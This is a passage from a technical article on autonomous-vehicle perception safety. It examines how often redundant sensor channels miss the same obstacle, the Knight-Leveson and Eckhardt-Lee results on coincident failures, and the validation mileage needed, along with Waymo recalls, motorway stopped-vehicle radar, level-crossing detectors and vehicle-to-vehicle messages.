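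Mobileye is also developing sensors for this purpose. AEE Mobility's *Mobileye* describes an imaging radar with enough vertical resolution to recognise a stationary vehicle under a bridge, the situation that leads many carmakers to discard radar echoes from stopped cars. If the radar works on the road as described, it would address one of the physical causes of the BlueCruise crashes.

Mobileye also claims that two separate channels need only tens of thousands of hours of validation data, compared with hundreds of millions for a fused system. This holds only if the channels rarely fail together, and Mobileye's page doesn't report how often they do. Its drawings show one subsystem multiplied by the other, which is valid if their errors are independent. The channels use different sensors, but they may share labelling rules, miss the same rare objects, and have their views blocked by the same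 truck. They also share safety rules, so an unsuitable braking assumption would affect both.

### The case for cameras alone

Tesla takes the opposite view. In 2021 it announced that it would remove radar from its Model 3 and Model Y cars built in the United States, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*. Part of the case for relying on cameras is that people drive mainly by sight, roads and signs are designed for them, and a camera is the only one of the three sensors that can read a traffic light. Cameras are also cheap enough to put in every car a company sells, and a large fleet encounters more of the rare objects that a network needs to learn.

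In August 2025, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, also argued that lidar and radar reduce safety through "sensor contention", asking, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" (Electrek, 2025). He was replying to Uber's chief executive, who, according to Teslarati, had asked why Tesla did not include lidar when a unit costs $500. Musk said that Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety, but he gave no figures in the statement. Electrek reports that Tesla engineers had tried to persuade him to keep radar.

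Park and colleagues measured an example of contention when they added a camera to two lidar-radar detectors. They grouped the recordings by how much snow, rain or fog obscured the camera image. The scores are out of 100.

| Detector | Clear image | Partly obscured | Fully obscured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-LRF, lidar and radar only | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
| 3D-LRF with camera | 69.8 | 68.8 | 25.4 |
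| 3D-LRF with camera and reliability estimate | 72.2 | 74.5 | 38.4 |
| L4DR, lidar and radar only | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| L4DR with camera | 81.5 | 77.5 | 55.6 |
| L4DR with camera and reliability estimate | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |

A fully obscured camera contributed nothing useful and lowered the first detector's score by 13.4 points. Musk's concern is therefore legitimate for a network that mixes its inputs without distinguishing good ones from bad, although the extra sensor that caused the harm in this case was a camera.

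Park and colleagues largely removed the loss by training a small network to estimate how reliable each part of the image is and suppress the unreliable parts. That estimate is itself learned, so a safety argument would have to cover it. The network is also trained only at image points where lidar or radar returned something, which makes the camera's contribution depend on the other two sensors.

The rule for combining detections matters too, as it did in Ford's emergency braking. In Nagao and Machida's tests, five different detectors together reached 95.6 percent coverage, but only a rule that always picked the correct detector could achieve that. Real voting rules raised the mean average precision from 0.522 for one detector to 0.609 at best.

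None of this shows that cameras suffice. On K-Radar, adding lidar to the camera-radar detector CRN raised its overall score from 41.5 to 66.4. Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, accepts that cameras are reasonable for a driver-assistance product or roughly human performance. But Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short* quotes him as saying that with weak sensing the safety curve "flattens out way too early". Both companies have a commercial interest in the question, and neither statement comes with data that would settle it.

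Dolgov also says that the sensors are complementary and "not backups to each other", which is in tension with Mobileye's approach. If lidar cannot do everything a camera does, a complete second channel without cameras will be weaker at some tasks, such as reading signals. This matters less for a monitor that only has to find solid obstacles, which lidar or imaging radar can do.

Disagreement between two channels is useful to a monitor because it may be the only sign that the main system has missed something. A car with only one channel never gets that sign. Musk's question about which signal to trust still needs an answer. Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) notes that two conflicting signals are not enough to establish which is correct, and that other developers therefore use at least three. Designers must separately decide what the car should do while the signals conflict.

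### Showing that the channels differ

Critics such as Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, hold that developers must demonstrate diversity rather than assume it. Measurements of overlapping errors support this view. Systems with different weights, different development teams and even different architectures still shared more errors than chance would produce, and nobody could have determined how many from a block diagram.

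Mobileye could reply that physics already provides part of the proof that the sensors fail independently. A lidar supplies its own light, so it still works in darkness that blinds a camera, and showing this does not require millions of miles of driving. This argument is sound for darkness, and largely for radar in fog, but the sensors' physics gives no reason to expect independent failures when the cause is labels, occlusion or rare objects.

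The evidence a developer needs therefore depends on the cause. For the physical causes, the developer can test each sensor in the relevant conditions and state its limits. For the learned causes, the developer has to run both channels on the same encounters, record each channel's output before any fusion, and compare it with a reference that neither channel helped produce. This rules out labels drawn on the car's own lidar data.

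## Estimating how often two channels miss the same object

The benefit of a second channel depends on the joint miss rate, which is the share of demands (encounters with an obstacle in the car's path) on which both channels miss the obstacle. The channels' individual miss rates set only an upper limit, because the joint rate cannot exceed the smaller of the two.

Suppose each channel misses 1 in 1,000 demands. If the misses are independent, both channels miss on 0.001 × 0.001 of demands, or 1 in a million. Now suppose that 5 percent of each channel's misses have a common cause, such as fog, that makes both fail together. With p for the miss rate and β for the shared fraction, the joint rate is

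βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.00005

That is 5 in 100,000, fifty times the rate expected if the channels missed objects independently. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, so removing every unshared miss from both channels would barely change the result. Reliability engineers call β the beta factor. It is easy to use, but its value needs evidence, and a guess of 5 percent is no better supported than a guess of 1 or 30 percent.

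### Why separate development does not make misses independent

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed where shared failures come from even when teams never communicate. They studied programs written separately to one specification, but the argument applies equally to detectors. Let θ(x) be the probability that a detector misses encounter x, if someone picks the detector at random from all those that a development process might produce. A clear view of a car at noon has a θ near 0, and a dark trailer across the road at night has a higher one. The derivation has three steps:

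1. Two teams work independently, so the probability that both of their detectors miss a particular encounter x is θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)².
2. Over all encounters, the joint miss rate is the average of θ(x)².
3. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance. With p for the average of θ, this gives

P(both miss) = p² + Var(θ)

Variance is never negative, so the joint miss rate is never below p². It equals p² only if every encounter is equally hard, which is never true on real roads. When the first detector misses an object, the encounter is more likely to be a hard one, so the second detector is more likely to miss the object too.

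Suppose 1 percent of encounters are hard, and each channel misses those with probability 0.1 and never misses the rest. Each channel's average miss rate is then 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000 as before. The joint miss rate is 0.01 × 0.1², or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times what it would be if the channels' misses were independent. In the table, the distribution of difficulty varies while each channel's average miss rate stays at 1 in 1,000.

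| Hard encounters | Probability of missing each | Joint miss rate | Second channel's miss rate when the first has missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 100% |

A test of one channel alone cannot tell these rows apart. In the last row, the second channel is worthless.

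The joint rate also changes with where and when the car drives. If a foggy month triples the share of hard encounters to 3 percent, the joint rate triples to 3 in 10,000 with no change to the software. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could represent shared failures for a similar reason: the probability of failing together varies from one input to the next. Their formula also averages over all the pairs of programs that the development process might produce, so a particular pair may do much better or worse.

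### Methods with different weaknesses

Two teams that use different methods may find different encounters hard. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to this case in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989). Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and the joint rate becomes

P(both miss) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if encounters that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. It can also be negative, in which case the pair is more reliable than independent channels would be, according to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*. The paper describes a negative value as unlikely, but also states that the Eckhardt-Lee result is the worst that can occur.

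Suppose a camera network finds 1 percent of encounters hard and a lidar network also finds 1 percent hard, with each network missing the object in a tenth of its hard encounters and in none of the others. If s is the share of the camera's hard encounters that are also hard for the lidar, the joint miss rate is 0.01 × s × 0.1², or s in 10,000. This ranges from zero with no overlap to 1 in 10,000 with complete overlap, and it is lower than the rate for independent misses only if s is below 1 percent. Darkness helps keep s low, but fog, occlusion and objects missing from both networks' training data raise it, and even a small overlap from these causes could push it above 1 percent. Using different sensing methods can therefore greatly reduce the joint miss rate, but a claim that the rate is as low as independence would give needs evidence.

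### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The classic measurement is the N-version programming experiment mentioned earlier, which Knight and Leveson reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine, working alone, each wrote a program to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 accepted programs on a million more tests and checked the answers against another program that had already been run on several million tests.

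Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. Yet at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders.

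The results for individual pairs matter most to someone assessing two particular channels. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and an Irvine program failed on every one of those tests. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. Another pair, with far more failures between them, shared 15, compared with an expected 11. All these programs came from the same process, so an assessor could not have used the way two channels were developed to tell whether they would fail together far more often than chance or only slightly more often.

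Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had championed the method, and several of his former students objected that the experiment used classroom programmers, a "casual programming process" and too little testing. They also claimed that their own study had produced different results. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. They also wrote that the rival study had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures coincided. Counting identical faults can miss coincident failures because seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. A NASA-led group later ran 20 programs, developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended,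 and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence. The critics may still be right that a stricter process would reduce the overlap, but they had no data to show it. Redundancy still helped in the experiment. According to the figures in the reply, groups of three programs that voted by majority failed on 0.00004 of the tests, about 17 times less often than a single program. A designer who assumed independence and multiplied the individual rates would have expected a failure rate of about 0.000001, an improvement of several hundred times.

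### A second channel simple enough to be perfect

Because one cannot simply multiply two channels' failure rates, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) multiply different quantities in *Reasoning About the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. Their example is the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has two channels that can each shut down the reactor. The first runs about 100,000 lines of code, so its assessors could require only that it fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. The second is hard-wired and simple enough that it might contain no design fault, so Littlewood and Rushby call it "possibly perfect".

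Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand, and q the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that some demand exists on which its design would fail. If the simple channel is perfect, the system survives every demand. The system can therefore fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect:

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × q

We can multiply p_A by q because q is the probability that the other channel's design has a fault, and a difficult demand does not change whether it has one, even though it makes the complex channel more likely to fail. The resulting bound is cautious because it assumes that a faulty channel fails every time the complex channel does. If p_A is 1 in 1,000 and q is 1 in 100, the probability that the system fails on a demand is at most 1 in 100,000.

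An assessor knows neither p_A nor q exactly, and their doubts about the two may be correlated. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the Probability of Failure on Demand*, build on the bound as a way around the dependence between the channels' failures, but it doesn't remove the dependence between the assessor's beliefs. Suppose the assessor thinks the developers are equally likely to have understood the hazards well, making p_A 0.0002 and q 0.002, or badly, making them 0.0018 and 0.018. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, which multiply to 1 in 100,000, but the average of the two products is 1.6 in 100,000.

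A monitor with geometric detection resembles the simple channel at Sizewell. The monitor's code is short, and a proof can show that it finds every obstacle that meets the detectability model's conditions. But Littlewood and Rushby apply "perfect" to the whole channel, not only its software, and even perfect code cannot detect a black car in fog if the lidar receives no echo from it. They also mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, caused by a poor algorithm for removing spikes from sensor data. The aircraft's flight control software was diverse, but this algorithm had no diverse backup. The noise filter in a geometric detector could have a similar flaw.

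The bound can be extended to cover these failures. Let u be the share of the main system's misses that occur when the geometric detector's physical conditions do not hold. The detector then fails only if its design is imperfect or the conditions are broken, so

P(both miss) ≤ p_A × (q + u)

The value of u is easy to underestimate because it is a share of the main system's misses, not of all driving. If the detector's conditions fail on only 1 percent of encounters, but the main system misses obstacles there at 20 times its average rate, u is 20 percent. With p_A at 1 in 1,000 and q at 1 percent, the bound is 2.1 in 10,000. Almost all of that comes from u, so a more rigorous proof of the code would hardly lower the bound. Recognising fog and slowing the car until the detector's conditions hold again would lower it much more. A geometric detector therefore qualifies as possibly perfect only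 within its stated conditions, and only if something reliable keeps the car inside them.

### How much driving a claim needs

If a channel misses a fraction p of demands, it gets through n independent demands without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is no higher than p, a tester needs this probability to be 5 percent or less, which gives

n ≥ −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p

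The next table applies this "three over the rate" rule to a car that meets an obstacle in its path once every 1,000 km, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Claim | Demands without a failure | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| One channel misses at most 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 million km |
| Both miss together on at most 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 300 million km |
| Both miss together on at most 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 3 billion km |

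A single failure raises the required number of demands to about 4.7 / p. A channel must also be considerably better than claimed to have a fair chance of passing. For an even chance of completing 3,000 demands without a miss, its true miss rate must be about 1 in 4,300.

If two channels miss objects independently, a developer can test them separately, show that each misses at most 1 in 1,000, and multiply the rates to get a joint miss rate of at most 1 in 1 million. For 95 percent confidence in the combined claim, each test needs about 3,700 demands, so the two tests take 7,400 demands instead of the 3 million needed to test the pair together. But two channels with the same hard encounters could have a joint miss rate of 1 in 10,000 and do just as well in both tests, so passing them does not justify multiplying the rates.

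Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how many labelled images it would take to test perception directly against human drivers in Germany, who by their estimate cause at most one fatal accident per 250 million km. After allowing for statistical confidence, the greater safety people expect from machines and other causes of accidents, they arrived at 1.5 trillion images in the best case. Labelling them would cost more than a trillion euros, about a third of Germany's annual economic output.

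Two independent channels would reduce the best case to 52 million images. With error correlation ρ and the same miss rate p for both channels, the joint rate is approximately

P(both miss) ≈ ρp + p²

so for rare misses even a small ρ dominates. At ρ = 0.01, the requirement rises to 37 billion images. The correlations in their experiments were far higher, about 0.25 even with different views of the object. They concluded that redundancy might save a factor of ten at most. Some of their inputs, such as how much safer than people a machine should be, are openly rough, but the effect of ρ does not depend on them.

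Showing that ρ is small takes as much data as testing the joint rate directly. For a joint rate of 1 in a million, ρ must be no larger than about 0.001, and Gottschalk and colleagues' formula then requires roughly 3 to 4 million demands. So many are needed because only the first channel's misses provide information about the overlap. Suppose a developer wants to show that the second channel misses no more than 1 percent of the objects the first one misses. By the rule of three, this takes 300 misses by the first channel, all caught by the second. At 1 miss per 1,000 demands, collecting them takes 300,000 demands, the same number as a direct test of the joint rate. The developer has less data to label but has to drive just as much. Staged obstacles and fault injection can produce misses faster, but those misses may differ from the ones that happen on the road.

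Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reached the same conclusion for software with extreme reliability targets, and added that subjective arguments are too weak to justify treating independence as an axiom. A large fleet's recorded data may be enough to estimate a rate of joint misses of 1 in 100,000, but not rates much lower than that. Claims about those lower rates have to rest on arguments like the one for a possibly perfect channel.

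### From missed hazards to accidents

Estimating how often accidents happen requires combining the miss rate per demand with how often demands occur and how they end. *Modelling Road Hazards and the Effect on AV Safety of Hazardous Failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022), from City University London and Intel, does this with a model in which the car moves at random between states: no hazard, a perceived hazard, an overlooked hazard, a hazard perceived late, a false alarm, and an accident.

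The frequency of hazards came from drone recordings of German motorways. A hazard meant that two vehicles could collide within 5 seconds if the rear one accelerated while the front one kept braking or braked at 2 m/s². Hazards arose about 18 seconds apart, so a car would meet more than a million of them in 9,100 hours, a little more than a year of continuous driving. The probability of an accident in that time was almost 2 percent if perception missed 1 in 10,000 hazards, and 8 percent if it missed 5 in 10,000.

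Failures of the safety monitor had a larger effect. If the car failed to respond safely to 1 in a million of the hazards it had perceived, the probability of an accident rose to about 80 percent. The effect is larger because the model assumes that every monitor failure leads to an accident, while the car eventually perceives nearly every overlooked hazard, and a hazard perceived late leads to an accident only about once in 10,000 cases. The probability of an accident from overlooked hazards is roughly proportional to that last number. How long a hazard stayed overlooked hardly mattered, because the model gives short and long delays the same probability of an accident. On the road, a longer delay can leave the car without enough room to stop.

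The monitor in this model acts only on hazards that perception has recognised, so it is a dependent monitor. An independent monitor would also act on hazards that perception misses. If it caught nine in ten of those in time, the 2 percent would fall to about 0.2 percent. A developer has to measure the second channel's miss rate on hazards that the first has missed, because the fraction the monitor catches is one minus that rate.

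### Measuring the overlap in driving logs

A developer with two channels in the same cars can estimate their overlap in six steps:

1. Define a demand as a whole encounter, not a single image. Count a report as a detection only if it comes early enough for the car to stop.
2. Record each channel's output before any fusion, along with the raw sensor data.
3. List the encounters from a reference that neither channel helped to produce.
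4. Sort the encounters into four groups: detected by both channels, missed only by the first, missed only by the second, and missed by both.
5. Calculate the joint miss rate with an upper confidence limit, and the second channel's miss rate on encounters that the first missed.
6. Repeat the calculation separately for night, fog, occlusion and unusual objects, then weight the results by how often each condition occurs where the cars will drive.

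Suppose the logs contain 20,000 encounters, of which the first channel missed 40, the second missed 60, and both missed 6. If the channels failed independently, we would expect 0.12 joint misses, one-fiftieth of the number observed. The joint miss rate is 3 in 10,000, with a 95 percent upper limit of about 6 in 10,000. The second channel missed 15 percent of the encounters that the first one missed. A new version of either network may have different weaknesses, so the developer has to repeat the measurement after each update.

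Step 3 is the hardest. If the channels' own reports are the only record of what was on the road, an obstacle that both missed never enters the data. In the example, the developer would find 19,994 encounters, with 34 misses by one channel, 54 by the other and none by both. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of 1.5 in 10,000 for the joint miss rate, half the true figure. More driving would make this worse, because the limit would keep falling while the joint misses would still be missing from the data.

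Statisticians can use the other three counts to estimate how many objects both channels missed, much as biologists estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. The standard formula multiplies the two counts of objects that only one channel missed and divides by the number that both detected: 34 × 54 / 19,906 ≈ 0.09. The true number is 6. The estimate is far too low because the formula assumes that the channels miss objects independently, which is the assumption under test. Knight and Leveson criticised earlier software experiments for a similar flaw. The experimenters had taken agreement between two programs as proof that both were right, so they could not have noticed an error that both programs shared.

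Several outside references are available, but each has gaps. Drones and roadside cameras observe the road independently of the car, but only in a few places. People can review raw recordings, but they too may overlook a dark object at night. Software can trace an obstacle backwards from the moment the car was close to it, but software that relies on either channel's detections never finds an obstacle that both missed throughout. If the driver suddenly brakes or swerves when neither channel has reported anything, both may have missed an object, but this method leaves out cases where the driver noticed nothing either.

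Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that a stronger network could label the recordings, with a smaller hand-labelled set to check how its errors relate to those of the network under test. This would be much cheaper than labelling everything by hand, but if the stronger network misses the same rare objects as the two channels, those joint misses will not be counted. If a reference finds only four of the six joint misses in the example, the estimate is a third too low. A developer can test for this by placing known obstacles on a closed road and counting how many the reference finds.

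## Using maps, roadside sensors and messages from other vehicles

All the sensors on a car have roughly the same viewpoint, so a truck or the top of a hill can hide a stopped vehicle from camera, radar and lidar. This is why occlusion was a shared cause for every pair of onboard channels compared above. A map made on earlier drives, a sensor on a pole beside the road, or another vehicle with a clear view can supply the missing information. But the car usually needs a radio or an estimate of its own position to use it, and both belong in the dependency graph.

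### Subtracting the mapped background

A prior map is a three-dimensional record of the road and the fixed objects around it. A monitor can use one to find new objects without a trained network:

1. Localisation estimates the car's position t and orientation R on the map.
2. Software converts each live lidar point p to map coordinates, q = Rp + t.
3. If q lies within a distance τ of a mapped surface, the software treats it as background.
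4. It groups the remaining points into unknown objects.

The threshold τ has to allow for localisation errors. With a position error e and a heading error ε, it must be at least e + D tan ε at distance D, plus an allowance for lidar noise. Errors of 10 cm in position and 0.2 degrees in heading require a threshold of half a metre at 116 m, so at that range the software may treat a person standing against a crash barrier as part of the barrier. A pitch error of 0.2 degrees shifts the apparent height of the road by 40 cm at the same distance, which would not hide a stopped car but might hide a tyre lying in the lane.

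The map also gives the height of the road ahead, which a monitor needs on hills to distinguish a stopped vehicle from an overhead sign. A map of bridges and signs can also let a radar system keep echoes from stationary objects without braking at every bridge. Tesla announced such a list in 2016. Once several of its cars had safely passed a stationary radar object, the company would add the object's location so that later cars would not brake for it. If a car breaks down directly under a listed bridge, the system may ignore the car's echo along with the bridge's.

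Subtracting the background creates a further risk, because it also removes fixed objects in the car's path. A monitor therefore has to check the planned path against the mapped surfaces as well as the unknown objects. The check against mapped surfaces works even when the camera misses a barrier, as happened in the Mountain View crash, if the barrier is on the map and the car's estimated position is correct.

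Many automated cars calculate their position by matching live lidar or camera data to the map. Dirt on the lidar window can therefore remove the points on an obstacle and make the position less accurate. Satellite navigation and motion sensors can provide a separate estimate of position, although satellite signals are poor in tunnels and between tall buildings. Companies may also use neural networks to label lanes and road edges in the map. If those networks share training data with the ones in the car, the map may omit the same kinds of object that the car fails to detect.

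### Poles, gates and roadworks

On 21 May 2024, a driverless Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. No passengers were on board and nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covered 672 vehicles, lists four conditions that together could lead to such a collision:

- The pole stood within the road boundaries, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
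- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- No other object nearby would have made the car steer clear.

Either the map or the damage score could have kept the car from hitting the pole, but neither did. The map lacked an edge that Waymo's own mapping specification required. This was not the usual problem of an outdated map, because the pole was permanent. Waymo sensibly corrected both the software and the map, since correcting only the map would leave the car exposed to the next omission.

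A map is less useful for objects that move in place. It can mark where a gate is, but the car has to sense whether the gate is open. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. Federal investigators had cited seven, and Waymo reported nine more, none with injuries. The remedy for the 1,212 recalled vehicles was a software update alone.

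Roadworks can make a map out of date overnight. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times in April 2026. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the works or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. It restricted freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles.

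The Phoenix closures were planned, so information about them existed before any car arrived. Waymo's response included operational changes to identify such zones better. Some US road authorities already publish roadworks data in a common digital format, the Work Zone Data Exchange. A monitor could use such a feed to forbid entry to a closed ramp even if the cameras don't recognise the sign. It would still need onboard detection for emergency repairs and for works that start early or extend beyond the published limits.

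### Stopped-vehicle radar on English motorways

A roadside sensor can cover a stretch of road long before a car reaches it. On England's all-lane-running motorways, which have no hard shoulder, National Highways uses radars that raise an alert when a vehicle stops in their field of view.

Mounting a radar on a roadside pole removes much of the difficulty that made Ford's cruise control ignore stationary objects. The radar can distinguish a stopped car from a bridge because it detected the car moving a moment earlier.

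The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which oversees National Highways, publishes the results each year, most recently in its *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026). The 2022 figures come from ORR's first review, as reported in Highways' *Smart motorway failings 'simply unacceptable'*.

| Measure | Requirement | 2022 | 2024, 12 schemes | 2025, 25 schemes |
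|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicles detected | At least 80% | 67.5% | 86% | 85% |
| False alerts, as a share of all alerts | Under 15% | 63.8 to 83.5%, by region | 6% | 5% |
| Average time to an alert | At most 20 s | 43 to 65 s in four of five regions | 12.9 s | 16.2 s |

TransportXtra's *Safety targets being missed on smart motorways, ORR finds* quotes a warning from the regulator, ORR, that the false alerts in 2022 automatically triggered obstruction messages on roadside signs and could lead to real alerts being missed. National Highways then changed the software. In the first tests on three stretches of motorway, ORR reported detection rates of 91 to 97 percent and average delays under 10 seconds. The later national figures were worse, so the first three sites were a poor guide to the whole network.

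A late alert may be as useless to a monitor as no alert. ORR reports that 88 percent of detected vehicles triggered an alert within 20 seconds, but Ames (2025) pointed out in *SVD performance worsening, new data suggests* that this kind of figure leaves out the vehicles the radar missed. In 2025, the radar detected 786 of 926 stopped vehicles. Since 88 percent of 786 is about 692, the system reported roughly 75 percent of all stopped vehicles within 20 seconds.

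Some sites also perform worse than the national averages. The system on one stretch of the M1 detected 76 percent of stopped vehicles and took 25.1 seconds on average, compared with 7.5 seconds on a stretch of the M27. The samples are small. One of the sites that failed the detection target had a sample of 29 stopped vehicles, but it has now failed three years running. In the 2024 tests, according to Ames, the system there detected only 69 percent.

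The testers compare the radar's alerts with recorded video, which the radar did not produce. This avoids the worst flaw in measuring missed detections, but the sample is selective. Highways' *Stopped vehicle detection hits target but 85% of testing data unusable* reports that an earlier round excluded 3,286 of 3,850 alerts because the video was inconclusive. Of the remaining events, 80 percent were in emergency areas beside the road and only 20 percent were in live lanes, where a stopped car is most dangerous.

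A roadside radar system that misses 15 percent of stopped cars could not serve as the only monitor. It could still be a valuable addition, because most of its likely failures, such as faulty equipment or vegetation in front of the radar, have little to do with why an approaching car's camera would miss a stopped car. If the two systems' misses were independent, the radar would also miss about 15 percent of the stopped cars that the approaching car missed, but nobody has published how often both miss the same one.

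A single fault can also disable several pieces of roadside equipment at once. On 28 June 2025, a power failure disabled the radar, signs, signals and video on about 1.3 km of the M25 for almost 34 hours. Operators reduced speeds and sent patrols. Ames quotes the president of the AA, a British motoring organisation, about a failure on a section of the M62 that lasted almost a month.

Control-room operators check an alert on video before they set the signals, and the signs and signals are meant for human drivers. An automated car that reads them with its camera still depends on learned perception. To get an independent warning, the car would need to receive the alert directly as data.

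### Level crossings with the highest integrity level

Railways have given roadside obstacle detection more authority than motorways have. At a level crossing, where a road crosses the tracks, the detector has to confirm that the area between the closed barriers is clear before a train may proceed. If the detector fails or cannot confirm this, the train waits. The lidar certificates described earlier follow the same rule, letting a car continue only with evidence that the road is clear.

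According to Rail Engineer's *Obstacle detection for level crossings*, an obstacle detector must find a small child or someone who has fallen, but ignore newspapers, empty boxes, fog and falling snow. Radar helps with the boxes because some harmless low-density objects do not produce an echo strong enough to be detected. It can therefore avoid some false detections that geometric lidar methods cannot rule out from shape alone.

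Network Rail, which runs Britain's main railway infrastructure, required its level crossing detection system to detect a nine-year-old lying on the crossing. According to LB Foster's *Level crossing obstable detection systems*, a supplier's case study, engineers translated this into a requirement to detect any object 115 mm in size. A lidar can measure an object's size, so the system does not have to recognise a child, a class that no formula defines.

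The Japanese company IHI makes a widely used lidar detector. Its software keeps the points above the crossing surface, groups nearby points and calculates each group's position and size. Two sets of hardware process the data and compare their results. Rail Engineer, citing information from IHI, reports about 3,000 installations and certification to Safety Integrity Level (SIL) 3, or SIL 4 for the Italian market. SIL 4 is the highest level in the general standard for electronic safety systems. The duplicated processors protect against hardware faults, but both receive their data from a single laser unit, so they share its blind spots.

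An obstacle can also fall below the detector's specified limits. *Enhancement of detection functions of a 3D-laser-radar-type obstacle detection system* (Yao, Kitamura and colleagues, 2020) describes lidar units at more than 800 crossings of the East Japan Railway Company. To avoid false alarms from growing grass, the units ignored everything below a certain height, so they could miss a person who had fallen. The researchers added one rule that keeps following an object after it drops below the threshold and another that adapts the threshold to the shape of the ground. After a field test of about two years at one crossing, they reported that the new functions worked well.

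The first rule helps only if the detector has already found the person while they were upright. The second makes the height limit more precise, but something flat enough can still be below it.

Italy is now installing such systems widely, and Ferrovie.it reports a budget of 97.5 million euros for a single year. CIFI's *La sicurezza dei PL*, a set of slides from an Italian railway engineers' association, describes a SIL 4 system that uses radar or laser to detect stationary or moving vehicles between closed barriers. Its stated purpose is to detect motor vehicles, so an assessor could not assume that the SIL 4 rating also covers detecting a fallen pedestrian.

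GCF, an Italian railway contractor, announced in *Sicurezza passaggi a livello* (2026) that the national network operator had approved its SIL 4 radar system for level crossings on 30 April. Railway-News' *GCF's radar-based level crossing protection system clears Italy's toughest safety test* describes the radar as derived from automotive technology. This suggests that the sensor hardware is not the main obstacle to a high integrity level. A car at 75 mph has none of the advantages of a crossing detector, which surveys one fixed area at short range, with barriers to keep traffic out and a train that can wait.

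A system can also have high integrity and still be of little use. Rail Engineer describes an early SIL 4 system in Italy that sent microwave beams across the crossing and reacted when an object weakened them. It was safe, but temperature changes, rain and condensation disturbed it so much that its availability was low.

### Garages that drive the cars

Automated valet parking gives the infrastructure even more control. Bosch and Mercedes-Benz developed such a service in a garage at Stuttgart airport. The driver leaves the car at the entrance, cameras in the building monitor the driving lanes, and a computer sends the car commands to park. The German authorities approved the system for driverless commercial use in 2022.

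The garage's cameras can see around a pillar that blocks the car's own view, and low speed keeps the stopping distance short. A car at 5 km/h that brakes at 3 m/s² after half a second stops within about 1 m. The car can also stop whenever it loses communication, which would be dangerous on a motorway but is usually harmless in a garage.

In such a system, the garage is the main perception channel rather than a monitor. If its cameras rely on neural networks to find people, the original problem moves from the car to the garage. The car's ultrasonic parking sensors could then serve as the independent check, as long as they can trigger the brakes without authorization from the garage's system. Roadside units at junctions can have the same problem, since they often run neural networks on camera or lidar data. Their different viewpoint helps them detect objects hidden from the car, but it doesn't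 rule out shared errors if their networks learned from the same labels as the car's.

### Messages from other vehicles

Vehicles can also send each other messages by radio. A hazard warning reports an event, such as a breakdown, and its position. A collective perception message lists the objects that the sender's sensors have detected, and can describe the area those sensors cover. The European standard for collective perception messages, published in 2023, allows one to ten per second.

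The two types of message differ greatly in how much they depend on perception. A broken-down car that reports itself needs no perception, only a working radio, electrical power and an estimate of its position. A severe crash may destroy the radio and cut the power. Satellite positioning can also be wrong by several metres, enough to place the car in the next lane.

A collective perception message depends on the sender's perception. If a passing car uses the same perception network as the car behind it, both may miss the same stopped trailer. The message would then add a second viewpoint from the same kind of detector. A roadside unit with radar and fixed rules would add a second viewpoint and a different kind of detection.

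Direct short-range radio usually delivers a message within tens of milliseconds. Its range is typically several hundred metres with a clear line of sight, but trucks, buildings and hills can reduce it considerably. Messages sent through a mobile network reach much farther but take longer, and they fail where there is no coverage.

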